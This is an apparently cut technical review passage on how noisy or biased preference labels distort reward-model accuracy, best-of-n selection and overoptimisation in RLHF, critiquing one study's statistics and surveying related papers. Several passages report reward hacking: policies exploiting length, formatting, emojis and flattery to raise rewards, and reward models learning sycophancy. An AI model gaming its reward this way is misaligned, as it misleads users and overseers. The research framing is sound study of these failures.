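Wu reports that reward models trained with half the labels flipped ranked responses partly by length, even though long responses win as often as short ones under those labels. The evidence mixes Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, with Spearman's, which measures how closely their rankings agree. The Pearson correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with clean labels, 0.22 at both 10% and 20% flips, 0.29 at 30%, and 0.15 at 50%. The Spearman correlation at 50% was 0.39, the highest of any condition.

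Comparing 0.39 with the clean model's 0.16 would therefore exaggerate the change. Wu attributes the low Pearson figure at 50% to scores shrinking towards zero, but shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change a Pearson correlation. A curved relationship or a few extreme scores are more likely explanations. The rise from 0.16 to 0.29 is better evidence that noisy labels increase reliance on length, because both figures use the same statistic.

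Something similar may have happened to Afsharrad and colleagues. After they replaced every training label at random, their reward model performed at or below chance on most of RewardBench, as expected. But it scored 66.8% on the reasoning questions, higher than the 61.9% it scored when they replaced only half the labels. A reward model that has learned nothing about human preferences can beat chance on part of a benchmark if some surface feature happens to correlate with the right answers.

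### Choosing which labels to flip

When Wu chose which 30% of labels to flip, flipping the smallest-margin pairs did by far the most damage, while flipping the largest-margin pairs did comparatively little. Wu concludes that structured errors are far more damaging than random ones at the same rate, but flipping the largest-margin pairs was a structured error too.

A linear reward model predicts the opposite. At the start of training, each pair pushes the parameters in proportion to the difference between its two responses, so clear pairs push hardest. In a rough calculation that assumes margins are normally distributed around zero, the clearest 30% of pairs supply 58% of the push towards the right ranking, and the closest 30% supply only 7%. Flipping a pair's label reverses its push, so flipping a group of pairs reduces the total push by twice that group's share. Flipping the closest pairs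 should therefore leave about 86% of the original push, while flipping the clearest should leave −17%, which would start the reward model off in the wrong direction.

That calculation sorts the pairs by the size of their margins and ignores the sign. Including the sign doesn't explain the result either. A reward model with 67% accuracy gives about a third of pairs a negative margin, so the lowest 30% would mostly be pairs where the model's ranking already contradicted the label. Flipping those labels would make them match its ranking. Flips at the low end should therefore be milder under both ways of sorting, but Wu found the opposite. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence about which pairs matter most.

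There is better evidence for the basic claim that it matters which labels are wrong. *Learning Where It Matters* compares random flips with flips that depend on response length, using ordinary DPO and two variants meant to withstand noise. Length-dependent flips gave lower accuracy for all three methods at every flip rate. At 30% flips, ordinary DPO scored 54.3% with length-dependent flips and 58.5% with random ones. Dr.DPO, one of the noise-resistant variants, fell to 44.9% at 40% length-dependent flips, which means it ranked more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

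Individual numbers in this experiment are unreliable. For example, ordinary DPO scored worse with 10% length-dependent flips (51.7%) than with 30%. But the gap between the two kinds of flip is consistent, and it fits the earlier argument that errors tied to a feature make the reward model learn something false about that feature.

### From labels to selected responses

To see whether noisy labels led to worse responses, Wu ran best-of-n selection on 200 prompts with 64 sampled responses each. The reward model under test picked one response per prompt, and another reward model supplied the gold reward. Selection raised the average gold reward by 0.335 over a random pick when the labels were clean, but by about zero when half of them were flipped.

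The proxy reward rose with n in every condition, including the last. This was guaranteed, because the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first 32, whatever the scores mean. Even if the scores were random numbers from a normal distribution, the best of 64 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average. Wu nevertheless presents the rise as a sign that the failure is self-concealing, and a developer who monitored only the proxy reward would indeed have seen nothing wrong.

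The gold reward came from a reward model that Wu had trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so the test measures agreement with the study's own clean reward model. If clean reward models trained on this dataset share a mistake, such as scoring longer responses too highly, the gold reward will count that mistake in their favor. The 0.335 is also in the gold reward model's arbitrary units, so it doesn't measure how much better a person would find the responses.

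Nor is the result at 50% much of a guide to ordinary labelling errors, since labels with no information could hardly have produced a gain. The reordering figures for DeBERTa allow a rough estimate at lower flip rates. If the margins of the clean and noisy reward models follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the two models disagree about the order of a share

arccos(ρ) / π

of pairs. Disagreement on 11.3% of pairs, as at 10% flips, implies a correlation of 0.94. Disagreement on 20.4%, as at 30% flips, implies 0.80. The gold gain from best-of-n selection should be roughly proportional to this correlation, so it would fall from 0.335 to about 0.31 at 10% flips and 0.27 at 30%.

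These estimates are probably a little optimistic, because the same formula predicts a gain of about 0.07 at 50% flips, where Wu found almost none. Responses sampled from one policy may also be closer in quality than the test pairs, which would make them easier to misorder. Still, the estimated loss of about a fifth at 30% flips is similar to the 26% loss in above-chance accuracy and much smaller than the loss in DeBERTa's average margin. By this estimate, the drop in margin overstates the harm to best-of-n selection about as much as the raw drop in accuracy understates it.

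With DPO, policy quality and accuracy can move in opposite directions. In a language-model experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of labels at random and trained policies with their version of DPO, which gives less weight to labels that look wrong. Accuracy on clean pairs fell slightly as the flip rate rose. But judges preferred these policies in 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons with a policy trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. The extra noise is unlikely to have helped, and the differences between the three figures may be due to chance. Still, the results show that a small drop in accuracy need not mean a worse policy, particularly when the training method changes too.

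Researchers tested policies this way before RLHF was used for chatbots. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games using preferences between clips less than two seconds long. In most of their experiments, a program chose the better clip using the game's true score. That let them add mistakes at a chosen rate and judge the agent by its actual score, without a second reward model.

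Ibarz and colleagues' human annotators made mistakes on 5% to 10% of labels. Error rates in that range had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*, even though the loss allowed for a 10% chance that the annotator answered at random. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain no points and only a few labels provide information about the reward. A few mistakes among those labels can do a lot of damage. They also saw runs in which the agent's true score temporarily dropped while its learned reward went up, especially when the labels were noisy.

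## When the test labels carry the same errors

Wu flipped only training labels and scored every reward model on the original test pairs. A developer with a real labelling problem has no untouched test labels, because an annotator who misread the guidelines or a script that swapped two columns usually affected the held-out labels as often as the training labels.

### Random errors in the test labels

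Let A be a reward model's true accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs it would get right if every label were correct. Suppose a share ε of the test labels are wrong, and the reward model is no more likely to err on those pairs than on the others. It agrees with a label when both are right, which has probability A(1 − ε), or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − A)ε. The sum is

observed accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε)A

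If 15% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model would score 85%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 71%, and one with a true accuracy of 75% scores 67.5%, so a five-point drop in true accuracy appears as a drop of 3.5 points in measured accuracy.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove that observed accuracy rises linearly with true accuracy for classifiers with any number of classes. The model that does best on the noisy labels therefore also does best on clean ones, so developers can use a noisy validation set to decide when to stop training. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) makes the same case for choosing between models. Both arguments apply to preference pairs as long as the errors are random and the test set is large.

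Random test errors can make a labelling problem easier to notice. When Wu flipped 10% of the training labels, DeBERTa's accuracy on the untouched test pairs fell by 0.9 points, from about 67% to 66%. If the same fault had also flipped 10% of the test labels, observed accuracy would have been 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.66, or about 63%. Most of that four-point drop would have come from the test labels, not the reward model. But a developer would notice the drop only by comparing the result with an earlier, cleaner batch. If the errors had been there from the start, 63% would look like a normal score on a hard dataset.

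### Drops that chance can hide

Accuracy on a finite test set also varies by chance. If the observed accuracy is a on n pairs, its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). The squared standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their squared standard errors. For observed accuracies of 71% and 67.5% on separate test sets, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points with 2,000 pairs in each set and 2.9 points with 500.

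The table assumes 15% wrong labels and counts a drop as detected if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% threshold.

| Pairs in each test set | Standard error of the difference | Smallest observed drop detected | True drop that would produce it | Chance of detecting a true fall from 80% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,552 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points | 2 points | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4 | 67% |
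| 500 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 8 | 22% |
| 300 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 11 | 15% |
| 100 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 18 | 8% |

Wu's test set was unusually large, with 8,552 pairs. The six domains of RewardBench 2 average only about 300 prompts each, so a reward model could lose ten points of true accuracy in one domain without the results clearly showing it. Checking all six domains separately also risks a false alarm, because there is about a 14% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant drop when nothing has changed.

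Wrong labels account for much of the difficulty in detecting the fall. With perfect labels, the chance of detecting the same five-point fall would be 97% with 2,000 pairs and 47% with 500. When 15% of the labels are wrong, a test set needs about two and a half times as many pairs to match the statistical power of a clean one.

Developers can recover some of that power by testing the old and new reward models on the same pairs. Pairs that both models order the same way cancel out, and the standard error becomes roughly √(d/n), where d is the share of pairs they order differently. Wu found a d of about 20% at 30% flips. With that d and 500 pairs, the standard error falls from 2.9 points to 2.0, and the chance of detecting the five-point fall rises from 22% to about 42%. A developer who draws a new held-out split from each new batch of data loses this advantage.

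### How many real labels are wrong

Estimates of ε for real datasets are poor, and some of the published figures measure something else.

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and asked each to compare 20 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF test set. After half of the choices, participants had to justify their pick on a page that showed only one response. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps.

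The study tests whether people would catch a recording error if shown the result. It doesn't measure the error rate of preference labels, because participants had made their choices before the swap. Even as an estimate of how often people miss a swap, 91% is probably too high, because a swap counted as detected only if the written justification explicitly mentioned it. In 69 of the 200 trials, the justification described the response the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that many people remembered their choice and didn't read the page closely. Only 42 justifications clearly drew on the swapped text. Wu relied on language models for most of this coding. The sample is also small (all 18 detections came from 11 people), and professional annotation platforms often keep both responses on screen, which should make a swap easier to spot.

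The result suggests that asking annotators to confirm their recorded choices is a weak check. Asking them to choose again without seeing their earlier answers would probably catch more errors.

Wu's participants also agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with roughly 67% for the DeBERTa reward model on the full test set. The comparison is loose because Wu picked short responses for the human study, and the paid volunteers may have been less careful than the original annotators. If the gap is real, though, the reward model predicts the original annotators' choices better than new readers do, so some of its accuracy must come from habits peculiar to those annotators.

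Pan and colleagues' scan of public datasets produced its highest noise estimates for HH-RLHF (39%) and SHP (48%), but these estimates don't measure flipped pairs. The scan lists 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice the dataset's number of training pairs. They seem to have labeled each response separately, good if the annotator chose it and bad otherwise, and then used Cleanlab to find labels that conflicted with a classifier's prediction.

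Such conflicts are common even if every comparison is correct, because the classifier's input includes only one response from the pair. Suppose the two responses are independent draws from one policy, and the classifier measures the quality of each response perfectly. A response that is better than 60% of the alternatives still loses 40% of its comparisons, so "good" is the best prediction for it and is wrong 40% of the time. Averaged over all responses, the best possible prediction is wrong in 25% of cases, even with no labelling errors. The 39% figure is therefore much weaker evidence of noise in HH-RLHF than it first appears.

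The three low estimates, from 1.4% to 6.1%, come from datasets with ratings of individual responses, where this problem doesn't arise. These estimates can still be too low, because Cleanlab can't flag a mistake that its classifier has learned to make. For UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, the scan flagged 6.1% of labels. But *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that humans agree with only 59% to 68% of UltraFeedback's preferences. An independently trained reward model agreed with about 75% of them. Many of these disagreements are probably close calls, since GPT-4 often gave competing responses the same score.

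### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation tools, described the UltraFeedback bug in December 2023, when it released a model called Notus 7B. GPT-4 had written a critique of each response and given it an overall score. Argilla's staff sorted the preferred responses by score and noticed that some with the highest score, 10, had very negative critiques. They found hundreds of examples and later traced the problem to about 2,000 cases.

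UltraFeedback has roughly 64,000 prompts, so the bug affected at most about 3% of them, but the errors were systematic. A bad response with a score of 10 beats or ties every other response, so nearly all of the affected comparisons would be wrong. A held-out split of the same data would contain the same kind of errors, and a reward model would lose accuracy for ranking those responses correctly.

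While waiting for a fix to this bug, Argilla dropped the overall scores and averaged GPT-4's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. This new rule changed the preferred response in about half of the examples. Wu writes that correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, but Argilla's account doesn't support that, and the bug can explain only a small part of the change.

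The changes to the preference data also did not make half the labels better. Argilla trained Notus with the same recipe as Zephyr 7B, an existing model, and changed only the preference data. Notus scored 7.30 on the MT-Bench chat benchmark, while Zephyr scored 7.34. Notus won 91.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and Zephyr won 90.6%. The most likely explanation is that most of the changes were between responses of similar quality.

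Any rule for combining ratings also involves a judgement about what matters. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing UltraFeedback's four ratings to one verdict means choosing between helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict. The training and test labels come from the same rule, so held-out accuracy can't show whether that choice was a good one.

### Mistakes that annotators share

Random label errors pull every reward model's accuracy towards 50%. Errors that a reward model can learn are worse, because copying them raises its score. Let c be the share of pairs on which the reward model and the label are both wrong. They are both right on a share A − ε + c, so

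observed accuracy = A − ε + 2c

If the errors are independent, c equals ε(1 − A) and the earlier formula applies. Without that assumption, measured accuracy is a much weaker guide to true accuracy. When 15% of the labels are wrong, a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% could score anywhere from 65%, if it never makes the annotators' mistakes, to 95%, if it makes all of them.

Take 1,000 test pairs. In 800 ordinary pairs, 10% of the labels are wrong. In the other 200, the worse response flatters the user, and annotators choose it 70% of the time. Within each group, the reward model's remaining errors are unrelated to the labels. Here is what happens if further training teaches it to like flattery:

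| | Ordinary pairs ranked correctly | Flattery pairs ranked correctly | True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85% | 80% | 84% | 70.0% |
| After | 85% | 20% | 72% | 74.8% |

The reward model gets 12 points worse while its held-out accuracy rises by almost five points, so early stopping on these labels would keep the worse version. Toner and Storkey's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that errors are equally common everywhere and that the correct label is still the most likely. Noisy validation also worked in their experiments with some kinds of uneven error, but those used image datasets, where a mistaken label is less likely to reflect a taste that most annotators share.

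Checking whether annotators agree with each other doesn't reveal errors that most of them share. If 95% of annotators prefer a flattering response to a better one, any two will agree on about 90% of such pairs, and nearly always on the wrong response. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who share working conditions may develop the same bias, which agreement checks would then miss.

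Balancing the topics doesn't necessarily help either. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia (2026) analyse annotators who favour whatever view the user has expressed. These annotators reward agreement with users on either side of a debate, so a dataset that covers both sides equally can still teach the reward model that agreement is good. Shapira et al. conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses.

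Language-model annotators can have the same problem, even with instructions against it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers asked Gemma, a Google model, to choose between responses according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named qualities, and the weight on sycophancy came out positive. That weight is easy to see when the qualities are named, but an ordinary reward model would only have shown high accuracy at predicting Gemma's choices.

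Measuring how much of a shared bias a model has absorbed requires knowing something about the bias from a source other than the labels. *BA-DPO* (2026) gets this knowledge by planting biases of known size in UltraFeedback, then examines what the trained policies write.

### Shortcuts that work only on familiar responses

Even with correct test labels, held-out accuracy would still miss some reward model errors, because the held-out responses come from the same source as the training responses. A feature that happens to accompany quality in one split will accompany it in the other. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each task, a program used the true reward to correctly label 52,326 pairs of recorded runs. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, then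 used it to train a policy.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores when the spoon was further towards the back of the head, which on those runs meant closer to the mouth. It therefore ranked nearly all the test pairs correctly, but this pattern no longer held once the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward scored these failures higher than successful feeding, so poor policy training was not the cause.

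Tien and colleagues then added several kinds of noise to the training preferences, including random flips of 10% of labels. Policy performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. With two kinds of noise, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. In one of these, the simulated annotator chose according to the Bradley-Terry model and got only about 3% of labels wrong.

They also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance called EPIC that depends on which states and actions it covers. A distance of zero means that the two rewards are equivalent. For the feeding task:

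| Training preferences | Distance on the recorded runs | Distance on what trained policies did |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Bradley-Terry noise | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy preferences looked closer to the true reward on the kind of data developers would test it on, but was further from it on the behaviour the trained policy produced. The differences are small, though, and come from one task with three training runs per condition. The robots also failed badly with perfect labels, so noise worsened an existing problem. These reward models were also small networks trained from scratch, without the general knowledge of a pretrained language model. The success rates are stronger evidence than the distances, and they show that accuracy above 90% on familiar behaviour was a poor guide to the behaviour that training would produce.

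Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list response length, markdown formatting and emojis among the features that language model policies exploit to raise their rewards. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces widely used reward models' preference for such features to imbalances in their training data, where a feature like length can appear more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones.

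Removing one shortcut can push a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a per-token penalty from its reward. The responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident. The model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both problems.

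Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can be identical whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or gone too far. This is true even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the set. Their theorem does not show that such cases usually occur, but none of the 30 published bias corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule them out. That evidence would have to include responses from a policy optimised against the corrected reward.

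## How ranking errors affect best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection returns only the highest-scoring of the n sampled responses, so the order of the others doesn't affect the output. In a best-of-64 run, the user would receive the same text even if the reward model reversed the order of the 63 losing responses.

To see where the winner comes from, replace each score with its quantile u, the share of the policy's responses to that prompt that score lower. All n responses fall below u with probability u^n, so the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this to write the average gold reward of the selected response as

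∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

where Q(u) is the average gold reward of responses at quantile u. With n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time and from the top 10% almost always.

Accuracy weights responses very differently from best-of-n selection. If each test pair consists of two random responses to the same prompt, 2% of pairs include a response from the top 1% of the reward model's scores. If the model got all of those pairs wrong, it would lose only two points of accuracy, but nearly half of its best-of-64 picks would be bad.

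### What a point of accuracy is worth

Suppose, for now, that errors are equally common at the top and bottom of the ranking. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, model this case by treating the proxy reward as the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If the gold reward has variance σ_r² and the noise has variance σ², the correlation ρ between proxy and gold satisfies

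ρ² = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

The earlier formula for how often two reward models disagree, arccos(ρ)/π, also gives the share of pairs that the proxy misorders. Subtracting it from 1 gives

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Wen and colleagues call their integral for accuracy too complex to solve and evaluate it numerically, but this standard formula gives the same answer.

When a response's proxy score is s above average, its gold reward is on average only ρ²s above average, because noise accounts for the rest of the difference in score.

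*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that selecting by the gold reward itself would raise that reward by σ_r·M_n, where M_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables and is at most √(2 log n). Proxy rewards have a standard deviation of σ_r/ρ, so best-of-n raises them by σ_r·M_n/ρ. Multiplying this by ρ² gives a gold gain of ρ·σ_r·M_n. Selecting by the proxy reward therefore achieves a fraction ρ of the attainable gain for any n.

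| Accuracy | Share of attainable gain (ρ) | Gold gain per unit of proxy gain (ρ²) | Gold gain from best-of-64, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 1.06 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.38 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.90 |

When accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, the share of the attainable gain that best-of-n selection captures falls from 0.71 to 0.59, so the developer loses about a sixth of the improvement. Recovering the loss would take about 250 samples per prompt instead of 64. Above-chance accuracy falls by a fifth, so its decline is a reasonable guide to the damage in this model.

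The ρ² column is less reliable than the ρ column because it depends on the scale of the scores. A reward model that shrinks its scores to account for its uncertainty could have equal gold and proxy gains, but its share of the attainable gain would still be ρ.

Real gold rewards are not exactly normally distributed either. Aouad and colleagues plotted 8,192 gold scores for each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. Very good responses were therefore rarer than the normal model assumes, so best-of-n selection with large n should increase the gold reward somewhat less than the table implies.

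### Equal accuracy, unequal selections

The assumption that errors are spread evenly matters far more. Take a prompt with ten equally likely responses, whose gold rewards are 1 to 10, and three reward models that each make a different mistake:

- **Low-end errors:** it ranks the four worst responses in reverse order.
- **High-end errors:** it ranks the four best responses in reverse order.
- **One bad favourite:** it puts the response worth 4 at the top and orders the rest correctly.

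Each gets 6 of the 45 possible pairs wrong, so all three have an accuracy of 87%. The average gold reward of the selected response is:

| Reward model | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 5.50 | 8.47 | 9.32 | 9.96 |
| Low-end errors | 5.50 | 8.41 | 9.32 | 9.96 |
| High-end errors | 5.50 | 7.69 | 7.58 | 7.04 |
| One bad favourite | 5.50 | 7.05 | 6.34 | 4.21 |

Ranking errors among the worst responses have almost no effect on best-of-n, because it rarely selects them. In the ten-response example, ranking a bad response first makes selection worse than choosing at random by n = 32, even though the reward model orders the other nine perfectly.

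If the policy rarely samples an overrated response, best-of-n is unlikely to select it unless n is large. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can only return what the original policy samples, so the chance of finding such a response depends on its probability and the number of draws. Suppose the policy produces the response once in 1,000 samples and the reward model scores it above everything else. This error lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but best-of-64 would return the response for about 6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for about 63%. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that errors confined to the top share δ of scores have little effect until n approaches 1/δ.

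Some labelling faults could well make a reward model overrate particular kinds of response. The UltraFeedback bug gave top marks to about 2,000 bad responses, and a reward model that learned what those responses had in common would overrate similar ones. Random label flips don't consistently favour any kind of response, so the normal model probably describes them better.

### Overoptimisation

In the example, the bad favourite's gold reward rises at first and then falls, while the proxy reward can only rise. This pattern is called overoptimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the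 higher gold score as preferred. They reserved 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they selected responses with each proxy and checked the gold scores of those responses.

To put best-of-n and policy-gradient training on a common axis, Gao and colleagues measured how far each had moved the policy, using KL divergence. For best-of-n they used an existing formula:

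KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Before selection, a response's score quantile u is uniform, with density 1. The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence from the original policy is the winner's average value of log(n·u^(n−1)). The winner's average value of log u is −1/n, so the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 0.19 for n = 2, 3.2 for n = 64 and 10 for n = 60,000, so it grows slowly even as n becomes very large.

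Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold gain from best-of-n followed

gold gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. They chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more selection before the gold reward fell. More training pairs also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs barely beat chance.

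One example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, a small proxy reward model selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it selected a pothole, which the gold reward model scored higher than the sponge. Averages over many prompts are much smoother than this, but the pothole's score shows why gold scores need caution, since they also come from a reward model and can be wrong.

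The normal model can't explain the decline, because if the gold reward and the noise are independent and normal, a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, on which shortcuts such as favouring longer answers stop working. None of their labels were flipped, so overoptimisation doesn't require labelling errors.

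Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold reward model, with the others as proxies. The gold reward hardly fell for any proxy when the gold model had been trained with no added flips, but it fell for nearly all of them when the gold model had been trained with 15% flips. Proxies with similar accuracy could overoptimise to quite different degrees, and some were far from the curve that the normal model predicts.

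### When more samples start to hurt

Gui and colleagues later explained which errors cause the decline. They analyse gold rewards that have an upper limit, with independent errors added, and find that the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With normal errors, large errors are so rare that the highest scores still tend to go to good responses, and best-of-n keeps improving. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls exponentially, the gold reward levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, huge errors are common enough to account for nearly all the highest scores, and the gold reward eventually returns to that of a random response.

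Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n selection worse than random selection if the errors are largest for bad responses. In one of the simulations where Gui and colleagues saw quality fall for this reason, the reward model was still 82.8% accurate.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion for questions with right and wrong answers. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct responses have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect responses have μ_w and σ_w. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones are more spread out, the incorrect side catches up at roughly

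n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If a reward model scores correct responses two units higher on average than incorrect ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 respectively, it ranks 87% of correct–incorrect pairs correctly and the turning point n* is about 3,000. A reward model with the same means but a standard deviation of 1.27 for both groups would have the same accuracy but no turning point. If the gap between the means in the first case shrinks to one unit, accuracy falls to 71% and n* to about 7. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores how often the policy answers correctly.

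Yano and colleagues checked this against real scores by having highly ranked reward models score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and policy. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often had the larger variance. For some combinations, best-of-n selection did get worse as n grew.

Gui and colleagues found such failures to be uncommon at small n when they tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. Responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average in only 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, and all six involved writing code. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With Starling-7B, selecting from two or more responses always gave lower correctness than taking a single response, by up to 16.5 points.

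Accuracy also did better here than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues used either accuracy or the quality of the top-scoring responses to predict where limiting n would help. Accuracy ranked a case where the limit helped above one where it didn't 97.2% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the quality of the top-scoring responses, which is too close to tell which predicts better. However, they measured accuracy on responses from the same policies, which is a more relevant test than a public benchmark. With 32 responses per prompt, they also couldn't detect errors that matter only at n = 1,000.

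### Revisions to the 2022 results

The KL formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy with two equally likely outputs. At most, best-of-n makes the policy choose the better output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each possible response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include repeats. This is usually a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for one-word ones.

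Gao and colleagues had no simple law for the effect of dataset size, and the work by Aouad and colleagues fills this gap. In their theoretical model, the gold gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K can't exceed

σ_r √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, further selection can't raise this ceiling. Since K is roughly log n − 1, the useful range of n grows about in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. This doesn't predict when a particular reward model's gold reward will start to fall, and nobody knows p for a real dataset.

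Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the original design with open models and added a version with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Scoring each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by their mean minus a penalty for disagreement, kept the gold reward from falling at any n up to 12,500. Using the plain mean did not prevent the fall when the labels were noisy.

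This suggests that flipped labels add errors at the top of the ranking. Some of these errors differ between training runs, since taking the lowest score helped. With clean labels, combining scores improved the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model, and with noisy labels by up to about 75%. These figures are for n = 12,500, where a single reward model may be well past its peak, so the benefit at n = 16 or 64 could be much smaller.

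### Why small margins can be harmless here

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly will pick the best one, even if its margins are tiny or have shrunk unevenly. The only exception is when margins are so small that rounding creates ties. In bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, representable scores between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart, so scores closer than that can round to the same value.

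Flipped labels harm best-of-n by making the ranking noisier. The average margin is only an indirect sign of this noise, and in Wu's experiment it probably overstated the harm.

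## How reward spread and the place of errors affect policy-gradient training

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, but policy-gradient training also depends on the distances between them. A response that scores far above its alternatives moves the policy further than one that scores slightly above them.

Language models assign probabilities one token at a time, but the effect of training is easiest to see in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each complete response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. A small training step then changes the logit of a response y in proportion to

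π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the policy's probability for the response, r(y) is its reward, and the average covers all the policy's responses to that prompt. The difference in brackets is called the advantage. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a policy produces only the two answers about the sky, each half the time, and the reward model scores them 2.1 and 0.9. The average reward is 1.5, so the higher-scored answer's logit rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the other's falls by the same amount. If the scores were 1.51 and 1.49, the ranking would be the same but the step would be 60 times smaller. With two samples per prompt, RLOO uses each response's reward as the baseline for the other, so the advantages are the reward margins r_1 − r_2 and r_2 − r_1.

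### Reward spread and training time

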